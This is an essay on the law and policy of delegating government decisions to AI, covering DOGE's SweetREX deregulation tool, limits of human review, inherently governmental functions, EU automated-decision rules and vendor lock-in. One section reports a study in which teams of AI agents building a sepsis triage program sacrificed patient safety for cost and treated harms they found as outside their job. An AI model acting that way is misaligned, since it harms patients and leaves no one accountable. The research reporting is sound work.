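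They go further and argue that agencies that buy a model under Part 12 and use it to make rules generally can't comply with the duty to give reasons. This seems too strong. A list of training data would not show which facts determined a particular answer, and an official who does the analysis independently can defend a decision without that list. But if an agency wants to rely on the model's own judgment, the right to test and audit the model is probably worth a slower purchase.

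### How SweetREX treated disagreement

SweetREX is an AI tool for finding federal regulations to repeal. It is named after Christopher Sweet, an economics undergraduate who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. The tool runs mainly on Google's Gemini model. DOGE presented it to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in 2025. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, citing the Washington Post, reported that the tool had made decisions on 1,083 sections of HUD's regulations in under two weeks.

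The instructions for reviewers, released in *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), describe a tool that lists each section of a regulation in a spreadsheet and marks whether a statute requires it. Staff choose "agree" or "disagree", or exclude the section from the process. DOGE told them that the proposed eliminations were "the default case".

| Tool's finding | Reviewer's view | What the reviewer writes |
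|---|---|---|
| No statute requires the section | Delete it | No explanation |
| No statute requires the section | Keep it | About three or four sentences |
| A statute requires the section | Keep it | No explanation |
| A statute requires the section | Delete it | About one sentence |

Disagreeing with the tool takes more work than agreeing, whether it recommends keeping or cutting a rule, and it takes the most work when the reviewer wants to save one. A reviewer who is unsure about a section, or has hundreds to check, can finish sooner by agreeing. But a careful reviewer might often have reason to disagree, because some of the tool's criteria are matters of judgment, such as whether a rule's costs appear to outweigh its public benefits.

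DOGE's slides about the tool promised that agency policy and legal teams would "make all the decisions" and that lawyers would revise the drafts. A HUD spokesperson said the aim was not to replace staff's judgment, according to The Daily Beast. The spreadsheet had space for the email addresses of the people responsible for each section's policy and legal review, so it would be easy to find out who had approved a deletion.

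It would be much harder to find out why HUD repealed a rule. Reviewers had to give their own reasons only when they disagreed with the tool's recommendation or its reasoning. If a court asked about a repeal that the tool had suggested and a reviewer had accepted, the department might have only the tool's explanation and whatever its lawyers added later. An agency could avoid this by asking reviewers to write a reason for every deletion before they saw the tool's answer.

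FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports that the documents don't show whether the department wrote or repealed any rule because of SweetREX, and that HUD's inventory of AI uses doesn't list the tool. Goodwin and Salem cite reports that SweetREX wrote all the deregulations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees consumer lending. Even if those reports are right, they don't show how carefully officials there checked the text.

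Other agencies may face the same choice about how much work to leave to reviewers. According to Undark (2026), the Department of Transportation wants to get from an idea to a complete draft rule in 30 days, and an official there said Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to write one. Tech Policy Press reports that staff fear they would be left to "proofread this machine product".

### Does human review catch mistakes?

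Human review is the usual remedy for problems like these. The law or the agency's policy requires a person to approve the AI system's output, as WISeR's clinicians must approve every refusal. This gives the public someone to hold responsible, but it protects claimants only if reviewers can recognize a wrong answer and are willing to reject it.

In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave some participants a prediction from an algorithm and others the same prediction from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In one experiment with members of the public, people followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

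The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that these officials were more alert to discrimination because of a recent scandal in which Dutch tax authorities, partly with the help of an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The results complicate the common claim that people trust computers too much, but they don't show that review works, because people may defer too much to human experts as well.

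A larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, published in 2025, tested more directly whether reviewers stop bad advice. About 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with help from AI. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Some said in interviews that they put their company's interests before fairness. The participants were not government officials, but an official under pressure to clear a backlog may also put other goals before fairness.

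Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He argued that the policies could also do harm, because a promise of human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty system. He proposed that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their form of oversight works, and that the public then get a chance to review the plan.

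Review can also introduce mistakes, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an AI system refuses 1,000 claims and 50 of the refusals are wrong. Reviewers catch 30% of those, which removes 15 mistakes. But if they also overturn 2% of the 950 correct refusals, they add 19 new ones, and the total rises from 50 to 54. If they caught 60% of the wrong refusals instead, the total would fall to 39. An agency can't tell which situation it is in unless it measures both kinds of mistake. (An agency that considers a wrong refusal much worse than a wrong payment might still want the first group of reviewers.)

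Haim (2024) argues in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence* that the law should shape how officials use a system's output, rather than just require that a person take part in the decision. In a benefits office, that could mean showing reviewers the original documents next to the system's reading of them, giving them time to compare the two, and letting them overturn a result without a supervisor's approval. Idaho's appeal officials were supposed to review decisions but felt they lacked both the knowledge and the authority to do so. Staff shortages would make all of this harder.

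### The moral crumple zone

When review fails, the reviewer may take the blame. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame, which protects the system and the organizations behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened.

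One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the controls and stalled the plane. But automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and it returned control to them when the speed readings had failed. Blaming only the pilots leaves out the people who designed that division of work.

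An official who approves AI decisions could end up in a similar position. If a SweetREX reviewer agreed to delete a rule that a statute required, the spreadsheet would identify the reviewer, but the reviewer would not have chosen the model, made deletion the default or set the deadline. Disciplining the reviewer might satisfy critics but leave the next one just as likely to make the same mistake.

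This outcome isn't inevitable. Judge Griffen ruled against Arkansas's department rather than its nurses, and Australia's royal commission placed much of the blame on ministers and senior officials. Officials who ignored obvious errors can also shift blame onto the computer. A fair test of blame is whether the person had the information, time and authority to make a different decision. A reviewer who had all three and approved a plainly wrong refusal deserves some of the blame.

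### Shared responsibility among AI agents

The problem of many hands can also arise among AI agents, even though they have no careers to protect. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used five of Anthropic's Claude models to compare a single AI agent with a team of agents running on the same model and given the same task. In a typical team, one agent managed the project and divided the work among eight programmer agents.

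In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. The researchers designed the task so that no program could meet both, which forced the agents to choose between safety and savings.

Teams usually gave less weight to safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. More capable models don't reliably have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, about 3 points, in a second task on recommending news articles without spreading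 misinformation.

To find out why, the researchers had another AI model read the transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and to discover that it would harm patients. Those that did discover this were less likely to fix it. Many treated the problem as outside their assignment. That can be sensible for one agent with a narrow job, but it leaves nobody in charge of the whole program.

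The table shows how much different arrangements in the sepsis task improved on the ordinary team, after adjusting for differences between models. The last column gives the share of the improvement that disappears once the analysis accounts for testing, discovering and fixing problems.

| Arrangement | More sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
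|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 (could be due to chance) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, assigned to check the whole program and allowed to change anyone's work. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either. Adding more reviewers may therefore do little for a benefits office that runs several AI systems, unless one reviewer is assigned to check the final decision and has the power to correct it.

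This resembles Milward and Provan's finding that patients did best where one core agency coordinated the network. The similarity is suggestive, but hospitals and software agents are very different. The evidence on agents is also limited, since Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. They did not randomly assign agents to test or ignore problems, so these behaviors may not have caused all of the gap they seem to explain. In the news task, the same behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

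A safety lead also solves only part of the accountability problem. It can make a harmful mistake less likely, but an AI agent can't answer to a court or lose its job, so an agency that appoints one still needs a human official responsible for the result.

### Are logged AI decisions easier to trace?

People's decisions can be hard to trace too. Before Arkansas adopted its algorithm, nurses had wide freedom to set hours of care. The state said this invited favoritism, though recipients pointed out there was little evidence of it. Two nurses could give similar patients different amounts of care without anyone noticing. Fries argued that his algorithm's complexity was acceptable if it allocated care better.

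An AI system can record much more than a nurse would write down. A good log would include the documents the system received, the version of the model, its instructions, its output, and how long the official looked at the case before approving it. In the vacation payment example, the log might show that the payslip was clear, the system misread it and the official approved the refusal in 20 seconds. The agency would then know where to look for the cause. It could also test the system again on the original documents and search for other claims with the same mistake.

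Nicholas Caputo makes a broader version of this argument in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. He notes that a recent revision of a US air pollution standard, which changed a single number, took three years, drew 700,000 public comments and needed a 200-page introduction. AI could help courts, legislators and the public find the important assumptions in such a record with much less work.

Caputo proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system that documents its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. A major change to a model would require a new public procedure if it in effect changed the rule the system applies. Judges would give more weight to an agency's decision if the agency had audited its system against set standards. The proposal could work well for catching errors that affect many people, which courts often miss because they see only a few cases. But a good average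 score would not prove that a particular refusal was right, so claimants would still need a way to challenge their own refusals.

Caputo also separates understanding the reasons for a decision from knowing who is responsible for it. Logs help only partly with each. They can record a model's inputs and outputs without necessarily explaining why it produced them, and they can show who clicked "approve" but not whether that person had a real choice. If the vendor holds the log, the agency needs a contract that guarantees access to it.

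Older government systems often lacked a basic audit trail, as Calo and Citron point out, so better logs would be real progress. But they would have made little difference in Australia, where officials already knew how the system calculated debts. Logs could have led to consequences there only if someone outside the department had access to them and the power to stop the scheme.

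## Which government functions may not be delegated

Logs, better review and clearer responsibility help an agency manage a decision it has already delegated. US law also reserves some work for federal employees, no matter how cheap or skilled a contractor is. Congress and the White House wrote that rule to limit outsourcing to firms, but it is probably the closest existing model for deciding which government work AI should not do.

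### Inherently governmental functions

The Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act of 1998 required agencies to list the work that private firms could do. To set the limits of that list, it defined an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. The definition covers value judgments made for the government, including those about money and entitlements, and discretion in applying federal authority. It also covers carrying out the law in ways that significantly affect a private person's life, liberty or property. It normally excludes gathering information, giving advice and routine internal work such as running a mailroom.

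In 2011 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP), the part of OMB that oversees purchasing, explained how to apply this definition in Policy Letter 11-01. Contractors may not perform any function that a statute reserves for the government or that appears on OFPP's list of examples. For other work, an agency applies two tests, and a function that meets either one is inherently governmental.

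Under one test, only officials may perform functions that use sovereign power, such as arresting people and sentencing them to prison, even when the law leaves the officials little choice about the outcome.

The other test is whether a contractor would have the discretion to commit the government to one course of action when others are open. Many of the choices contractors make, such as which research method to use, do not commit the government in this way. Even when a choice does, a contractor may do the work if the agency sets a range of acceptable decisions, oversees the contractor properly and gives final approval where necessary. For example, an agency must decide for itself which surplus trucks to sell, but it may let a contractor sell them for any price between $8,000 and $10,000.

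The Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP) calls some work "closely associated" with inherently governmental functions. Contractors may do this work, but they could easily end up making decisions reserved for government officials. An agency must therefore consider using its own employees first. If it hires a firm, it must limit the firm's discretion, guard against conflicts of interest and assign enough qualified staff to oversee the work.

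| Area | Reserved for federal employees | Closely associated work that contractors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Regulations | Deciding what a regulation contains and how it applies | Drafting it and analyzing the options |
| Hiring | Interviewing and selecting people | Screening resumes under the agency's guidelines |
| Budgets | Setting policy and priorities | Finding facts and estimating costs |
| Choosing a supplier | Awarding the contract | Preparing a technical evaluation of the bids |
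| Managing a contract | Making the final judgment of a firm's performance | Recommending a rating |

A "critical function" is one that an agency needs in order to control its own mission and operations. OFPP's examples include analyzing burdensome areas of tax law for the tax agency's Office of the Taxpayer Advocate. Contractors may do part of this work, but the agency must keep enough staff who understand it, can manage the contractor and could continue the work if the contractor failed. This requirement is close to a legal duty to keep smart-buyer capacity. OFPP declined to publish a list of critical functions because they differ between agencies and change over time.

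### After the 2025 rewrite of the procurement rules

The ban also appears in Part 7 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which the Trump administration rewrote in 2025. *FAR Overhaul*, the official page with the new text, makes agency heads responsible for ensuring that no contract gives a contractor an inherently governmental function. Schwabe's *Part 7* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, shows that this rule changed mostly in wording. The new text keeps the ban and a list of 20 examples. Before an agency seeks bids, an official must still determine in writing that none of the work is inherently governmental.

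The new text is not final. Agencies first adopted it through temporary departures from the old regulation, and the formal process of replacing that regulation began only in June 2026 (Wakeman 2026, *Federal acquisition overhaul moves from plan to proposed rules*). The first four proposals cover acquisition planning (Part 7) and other matters (Law360, *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations*). A second round includes Parts 12 and 15, which affect how much an agency can find out about a model it buys (Wiley, *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*). The FAIR Act's definition is in a statute, so only Congress can change it.

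### Why agencies found the line hard to apply

Agencies had several definitions to choose from, and in 2008 Congress told OMB to develop a "single consistent definition." According to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* (2014), OMB responded partly through OFPP's letter, which kept the FAIR Act's wording and added the two tests.

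Public commenters on the draft letter disagreed widely about what its terms meant. Some asked OFPP to explain "sovereign", while others thought examples would be more useful than another definition. Many could not see how closely associated functions differed from critical ones. One pointed out that deciding a dispute can't be inherently governmental in itself, since private arbitrators do it even when a federal agency is a party. OFPP kept its test based on the nature of the function but conceded that the test might be of limited value.

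The official documents also differ. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a contractor may be a voting member of a board that evaluates bids, but OFPP's list mentions only nonvoting members. In a 2011 letter, OFPP added combat to its examples of inherently governmental functions, and it planned to update the regulation to match. Neither the old nor the new version of the regulation's list includes combat. A contracting officer could therefore get different answers from the two lists.

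Whether a function may be delegated depends partly on the agency's own staff, so even a single clear list would not have settled the question. OFPP bars a contractor from work so extensive, or so close to the final product, that officials no longer really make the decision. The same contract for drafting regulations could be acceptable in an office with five experts and unacceptable after four of them retire. Because the contract itself would not have changed, the agency might not think to check it again.

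Some commenters proposed a "principal-agent" test, which would have reserved functions for government employees when outsiders were hard to control and the risks were serious. OFPP rejected it because it expected the test to identify much the same functions but cause more confusion. For AI, it might have been the most useful of the three tests because it depends on how well an agency can control the work, whether a firm or a machine does it.

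### Does the rule reach AI?

The ban in the Federal Acquisition Regulation applies to contracts for services. It therefore covers a firm that reviews claims with AI, as the WISeR vendors do, although a statute can authorize work that the ban would otherwise rule out. GAO left open whether CMS could lawfully delegate the WISeR decisions to vendors. It is much less clear that the ban covers an employee who uses a chatbot the agency licensed as a product, because the employee performs the function and the vendor may never see the case. If the agency built the model itself, there is no contractor. In both situations, the agency can comply with the rule even when the model's output determines the outcome.

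OFPP's reasons for the rule apply more widely. It wrote that an official's approval of a contractor's draft cannot be a "rubber stamp", given when the government depends completely on the contractor's knowledge and cannot evaluate the draft or consider alternatives. Three cases show what would happen if agencies held AI systems to the same standard.

Suppose the Department of Transportation asks a model to draft a regulation on truck drivers' rest breaks. OFPP lets contractors draft regulations under specific policy direction, so it seems acceptable for a model to do so under the same condition. If officials ask only for "a rule that reduces fatigue at low cost", the draft will contain dozens of choices they never made, such as which trucks are exempt and whether loading time counts as rest. An official with two days to read 80 pages will probably accept most of them. If the official settled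 the main choices before asking the model to write them up, the official would have a much better claim to have decided the rule's content.

Whether ranking claims is only advice, which the FAIR Act normally allows contractors to give, depends on what happens to the claims at the bottom. If 1,000 households qualify for emergency rent aid but the fund can pay only 600, and staff pay from the top of a model's ranking by need until the money runs out, the ranking determines which 400 households are refused. If the fund could pay everyone, the ranking would affect only how long each household waits. A published points system, with set points for each child or each month of unpaid rent, would limit the discretion involved, and a contractor could probably apply it. With a model that learned its weights from old cases, officials have no comparable range of acceptable decisions to check it against.

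Refusing a claim is the clearest case, since the FAIR Act's definition includes judgments about entitlements. If a model drafts the refusals and an employee approves 400 of them in an eight-hour day, with one click each, the employee has 72 seconds for each refusal, including the time to open the file. The agency can say that an employee made the decisions, but OFPP's standard would rule out this procedure if a contractor had written the drafts, because the employee could not evaluate them independently. It would be odd to accept the procedure because software wrote them instead.

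A claimant could not sue under OFPP's letter, because OFPP stated that the letter creates no rights enforceable in court. The claimant would have to rely on other law, such as an agency's duty to give reasons.

### Rookard's inherently human functions

Landyn Rookard's *Inherently Human Functions* (2026) proposes a new category that could close this gap. Congress and the executive branch would designate certain high-impact decisions that humans must make. Sanchez-Graells, in *Can the robot procure for you?*, notes that Simon Chesterman's 2021 book *We, the Robots?* had already used the limits on outsourcing to help identify decisions in which a human must take an active part.

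Rookard admits that the existing rule has often "vexed and frustrated" agencies, but thinks its purpose is worth keeping. Some scholars have suggested that the rule came from constitutional limits on giving public power to private parties. Rookard argues from the historical record that Congress and the executive had the practical aim of protecting the government's independence, accountability and capacity from the effects of outsourcing. The difference matters for AI because a limit on private power would not affect a model that an agency owns, but the agency can still lose accountability and capacity by using it.

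The definition would focus on functions where automation could cause lasting, hard-to-remedy harm to people's well-being. If an agency wrongly withholds a $300 tax refund, it can pay the money later with interest. If it wrongly cuts a disabled person's home care, a correction three months later can't undo a fall or a hospital stay. Both decisions involve entitlements under the FAIR Act, but only the home care decision would clearly belong on Rookard's list. Loyola University's *Professor Rookard Focuses on Algorithmic Governance in Recent Law Review Articles* (2026) describes an article due in 2027 that suggests other likely candidates. In it, Rookard warns against using AI to sort people into rigid categories for decisions about health care, asylum and immigration detention.

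The test of harm to individuals fits regulations less well. A badly drafted rule on truck drivers' rest might cause a few more crashes a year, but it would be hard to identify the people it had harmed. Rookard's category would therefore work better as an addition to the present rule than as a replacement.

Rookard wants to fill in the details from the bottom up, giving priority to the groups that automation affects most directly. There is a good practical reason for this, since in Arkansas the people who lost home care found errors in the algorithm that officials had missed. But one applicant may insist on a human decision, while another in the same position would rather have a machine's answer today than an official's in eight months. If each program wrote its own list, agencies could also end up with as many definitions as Congress complained about in 2008.

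Inspectors general and ombuds offices, which investigate complaints inside agencies, would help enforce the designation. People directly harmed by improper automation could also sue. The right to sue is the largest practical difference from OFPP's letter, and it would give agencies a reason to take the list seriously.

A court would still have to decide what counts as a human decision. If one click were enough, an agency could comply by hiring people to approve the AI system's answers without reviewing them. The law could instead require an official to read the file and reach a conclusion before seeing the AI system's answer. That would be much stronger protection, but the agency would lose most of the savings that led it to use AI.

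### Could AI make fewer mistakes than officials?

Reserving a decision for people protects claimants only if people decide it well. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, start from the many ways in which officials get things wrong. They cite evidence that decisions on US disability benefits differ markedly from one official to another. They also cite a study of bail which estimated that an algorithm could cut jailing rates by up to 42% with no increase in crime. (That is an estimate from past cases rather than the result of courts adopting the algorithm.)

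They conclude that US law does not inherently bar the government from using AI, even to replace human judgment. They answer worries about delegation in three main steps.

1. When Congress delegates power, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. The Supreme Court has accepted phrases as vague as "public interest, convenience, and necessity". A machine-learning system needs an objective that someone can state mathematically, so its principle should be clearer than most.
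2. Courts distrust delegation to private parties because those parties may serve their own interests. An algorithm pursues the objective its operators set, so Coglianese and Lai see no risk of corruption in the algorithm itself, as long as the operators act responsibly and answer to the public.
3. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits, due process depends on a balance between the person's interest, the risk of error and the government's costs. A system that makes fewer errors and costs less should do well on this test.

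The argument about clear principles fits a model trained to predict one thing, such as whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. It is much weaker for today's general-purpose models, which usually get instructions in ordinary language. If an agency tells a chatbot to refuse claims without "sufficient evidence", "sufficient" is as vague for the chatbot as it was for the official. The point about corruption also depends on how the agency pays the operator. A WISeR vendor earns money from refusals, so the vendor's interests could influence the threshold it sets even though the software has no interests of its own.

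The due process argument is harder to answer. An AI system can be more accurate than officials on average and still do worse on unusual claims. Suppose 500 of 10,000 claims involve unusual circumstances, and officials get 8% of each kind wrong, while an AI system gets 3% of the routine claims and 43% of the unusual ones wrong. The system makes 500 errors in total and officials make 800, but 215 of the system's errors are on unusual claims, compared with 40 of the officials'.

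| Who decides | Wrong decisions on 9,500 routine claims | Wrong decisions on 500 unusual claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| AI system | 285 | 215 | 500 |
| AI system for routine claims, officials for unusual ones | 285 | 40 | 325 |

In this made-up example, a ban on AI causes 300 extra mistakes, and full automation makes things five times worse for people with unusual circumstances. The Court in *Mathews* wrote that procedures should suit the general run of cases rather than rare exceptions, so a judge might well accept full automation. Dividing the claims between AI and people works better than either, if somebody can tell which ones are unusual. It may therefore be best to delegate only part of a function, which a list of whole functions doesn't allow.

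Coglianese and Lai say an agency should automate a task only if it has enough money and expertise, a goal it can define precisely, and plenty of data representative of the people the system will be used to assess. They also distinguish AI that informs an official's decision from AI that sets a default or makes the final decision. They advise more testing and public involvement as the stakes and the system's independence increase.

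Coglianese and Lai disagree with Rookard mainly about whether good results could ever justify letting AI make the most serious decisions. They would compare the system with the officials it replaces, whereas Rookard would put some decisions off limits. The answer depends largely on how well an agency can measure rare but serious mistakes. If it can't measure them well, a good average result is a poor reason to remove the official from a decision about someone's home care.

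### Delegation within limits

Administrative law already deals with experts whom nobody can fully check. Legislators and judges often know less than the agencies they oversee, and an agency may drift from the goals Congress gave it. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws lessons from this for people who write rules for AI and might delegate some of that work to AI systems. The paper doesn't address whether agencies in general should use AI, but most of its lessons would also apply to a benefits office.

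Caputo's main lesson is that overseers can give experts real power without giving them all of it. Overseers can delegate for a specific purpose, state a clear principle to guide the work and keep some matters for people. For example, Caputo suggests that the use of autonomous AI in the military might need human rules or at least close human oversight. Overseers can also require experts to give reasons, keep a record of the evidence and let the public comment. Caputo adds that relying on someone more expert is not always bad, since Congress could never do all the work of the agencies it created.

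For example, an AI system could research and propose the threshold at which an AI company must examine a new system's risks in depth, and an accountable person could accept or reject it. Similarly, a benefits office could have an AI system propose a list of documents that prove low income, then publish the proposal for comment and have an official approve the final list. That seems safer than letting the system decide which documents to accept for each claim, because people can examine one list far more carefully than 50,000 decisions.

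Required procedures may constrain a model less than an agency. An agency that has to answer all major public comments must assign people to read them, and some of those people may change their minds. A model can produce a plausible answer to each comment even if none of them affected its conclusion. Caputo hopes that research into models' internal workings and reasoning will eventually let overseers learn more about a model than they can about an official. Until then, an agency would have to test whether a system's answers change when the evidence changes. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and leaves precise rules for delegation to later work.

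### A fixed list or permission in stages

A government could give an AI system more freedom in stages instead of relying on a fixed list of functions that may not be delegated. For example, a state could let an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

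An agency could use the same method for its own work, even though these prescriptions are medical decisions rather than government ones. The short list limits the harm from any mistake, and the stages let the state learn from experience. With a fixed list of functions, the state could only allow AI prescribing or forbid it.

The early stages can't reveal much about rare mistakes. If the system makes a serious mistake with one patient in 500, there is an 82% chance that none will occur among the first 100 patients and a 37% chance among the first 500. Even with no serious mistakes in 500 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%. That may be tolerable for acne creams but would be alarming for home care, where an agency would need thousands of cases before it loosened its checks.

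The stages in this example depend only on the number of patients. An agency could also require a low error rate before moving to each new stage, and return to the first stage whenever the vendor changes the model, so that it doesn't trust a new model based on the old one's record.

Granting permission in stages works best when there are many similar cases and mistakes show up quickly. The three earlier examples differ a lot in both respects.

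| Function | Similar cases in a year | When mistakes appear | What would suit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a regulation | Few | Often years later, in court or in practice | A fixed rule that officials decide the content |
| Ranking benefit claims | Thousands | Soon, if staff also examine a random sample | Permission in stages |
| Refusing a claim | Thousands | Only if someone decides the claim again | Stages where money can put things right, a fixed rule where harm would last |

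Budget pressure is also less likely to weaken a fixed rule. An agency that is short of staff has a strong incentive to decide that its AI system is ready for the next stage. It would help if someone outside the agency, such as an inspector general, had to agree.

### US rules on high-impact AI

No US statute defines an automated administrative decision or gives agencies a general legal basis for using AI, as Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman (2026) explain in *United States*. The main limits come from OMB's April 2025 memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, which binds executive branch agencies.

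The memorandum reserves no function for people. It sets conditions for uses that significantly affect people's rights or safety, which agencies label as high-impact in their inventories. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. People harmed by a decision should, where appropriate, be able to get a human review and appeal. If a system doesn't meet the conditions, the agency must stop using it for that purpose, although the agency's chief AI officer can waive some conditions in writing.

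These rules apply directly to AI, whether an agency bought or built the system, so they fill the gap the procurement rule leaves. One-click refusals would almost certainly count as high-impact, but a ranking of claims might not. The rules are also easy to replace. The Trump administration revoked the Biden administration's version but kept parts of it, and a later president could drop the rest without Congress's approval.

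### European limits on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, if a contract requires such a decision, or if national or EU law authorizes the decision with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for governments, because a country can pass a law to automate its own benefits office.

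Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated administrative decision only where a law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or room for judgment. This closely resembles OFPP's discretion test, except that it limits automation rather than contracting. A German office could automate decisions about a benefit that depends only on age and residence, but not one that depends on whether a family's hardship is "exceptional".

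In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also dealt with a system that supposedly only advised. A bank had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a ranking of benefit claims if staff almost always followed it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 generally classes systems for judging eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk, so their human overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output.

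A one-click approval would probably not get around Article 22. Guidance from European data protection authorities requires meaningful human involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An agency could help show that its review is meaningful by publishing how often reviewers overturn the system's decisions and how long they spend on each file. A very low reversal rate might mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is really checking, so the agency would also need to add known mistakes to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

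## Why delegation is hard to reverse

Moving an AI system back to an earlier stage of permission, or banning it from a function, works only if someone else can take over the work. An agency that delegated the work years ago may have nobody left who can do it, or may find that leaving its supplier costs more than staying. Economists call this dependence lock-in.

### From many bidders to one supplier

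The economist Oliver Williamson explained in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) how lock-in can follow even a fair competition. Many firms may bid for a contract, but once the winner starts work, both sides make investments that are worth little outside their relationship. The firm learns the agency's rules, and the agency builds its procedures around the firm. When the contract comes up for renewal, the firm therefore has a large advantage over its rivals. Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation".

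Suppose several firms would run an agency's claims system for $2 million a year, and changing firms would cost the agency $3 million. On a five-year renewal, the current firm can charge almost $2.6 million a year and still be cheaper than switching to a rival. But if the current firm has spent $1 million on software that only this agency can use, the agency can also press for a lower price by threatening to leave.

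An agency that uses a general-purpose AI model probably depends on the developer more than the developer depends on the agency. The developer sells the same model to many customers and loses little if one agency leaves, while the agency may have written hundreds of instructions and tests for that model. An integrator that has tailored a system to the agency's rules has more to lose than the developer, so its relationship with the agency is closer to the mutual dependence Williamson described.

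Britain's tax agency became unusually dependent on its suppliers. Margetts and Dunleavy report that its Aspire contract with Capgemini and Fujitsu, signed in 2004 and later extended to 18 years, was worth £10 billion and accounted for 84% of the agency's spending on technology. Across government, old systems that departments failed to replace limited the policies they could adopt. This degree of dependence on suppliers was avoidable, since European countries kept their contracts small and US law preserved more competition.

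### Four costs of leaving

An agency that wants to leave a supplier has to move its systems and get its data and records in a form that someone else can use. It may also have lost the staff who used to do the work, and the supplier may resist by lobbying legislators or going to court. With AI, how serious each obstacle is depends on whether the agency wants to change vendors or stop using AI for the task.

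| Cost | Replacing one AI vendor with another | Ending the use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical migration | Connecting the new model, rewriting instructions, repeating tests | Rebuilding forms, queues and software for caseworkers |
| Data and records | Exporting logs, instructions and test cases | The same, plus files complete enough for a person to decide from |
| Lost staff | Small, if the same people supervise the new model | Large, because the agency must hire and train caseworkers |
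| Supplier resistance | One vendor objects, but its rivals stand to gain | Every vendor in the market may object |

An engineer can sometimes change the model behind an application in an afternoon, but checking whether the new model does the job as well takes longer. Instructions that made the old model suitably cautious may make the new one reject too many claims, and 90% confidence may not mean the same thing for both models. The agency has to rerun its test cases, or first write new ones if the vendor wrote and kept the originals. Staff may also have arranged their work around features that the new product lacks.

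Supplier resistance is easy to overestimate as an obstacle to reversing delegation. The attempt to repeal Medicare's WISeR pilot failed in a party-line Senate vote, so a program can survive on the governing party's support, whatever its vendors do.

### What reverse contracting shows

Governments do bring services back in-house, which public administration scholars call reverse contracting. Amir Hefetz and Mildred Warner linked national surveys of how US local governments delivered more than 60 services. Between 1992 and 1997, governments newly contracted out about 18% of the services in the comparison and brought about 11% back. Between 1997 and 2002, they newly contracted out about 12% and brought about 18% back.

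These percentages include services that a government had never contracted out, so the share of contracted services that returned was higher. Some of the recorded changes may be errors, since different officials could have filled in the survey in different years and described the same arrangement differently. But errors would have to be very common to explain all of the changes, so the claim that delegation is irreversible is wrong for local services.

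In the 2002 survey, nearly three quarters of the governments that explained why they took a service back in-house cited poor quality. About half cited disappointing savings, and more than a third said their own operations had become more efficient. A contractor that lowers quality may therefore lose the work later, even if no court could have penalized it. This threat should limit how far contractors let quality fall, provided the government can notice the decline and still has another way to get the work done.

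Williamson's theory suggests that services needing only ordinary equipment and staff should be the easiest to take back. A city can buy mowers and hire staff, so it can resume caring for its parks within a season. Recovering a service is much harder when the government has given up a specialized asset or signed a very long contract. In 2008, Chicago leased its parking meters to investors for 75 years, for about $1.15 billion, and it can't simply take them back.

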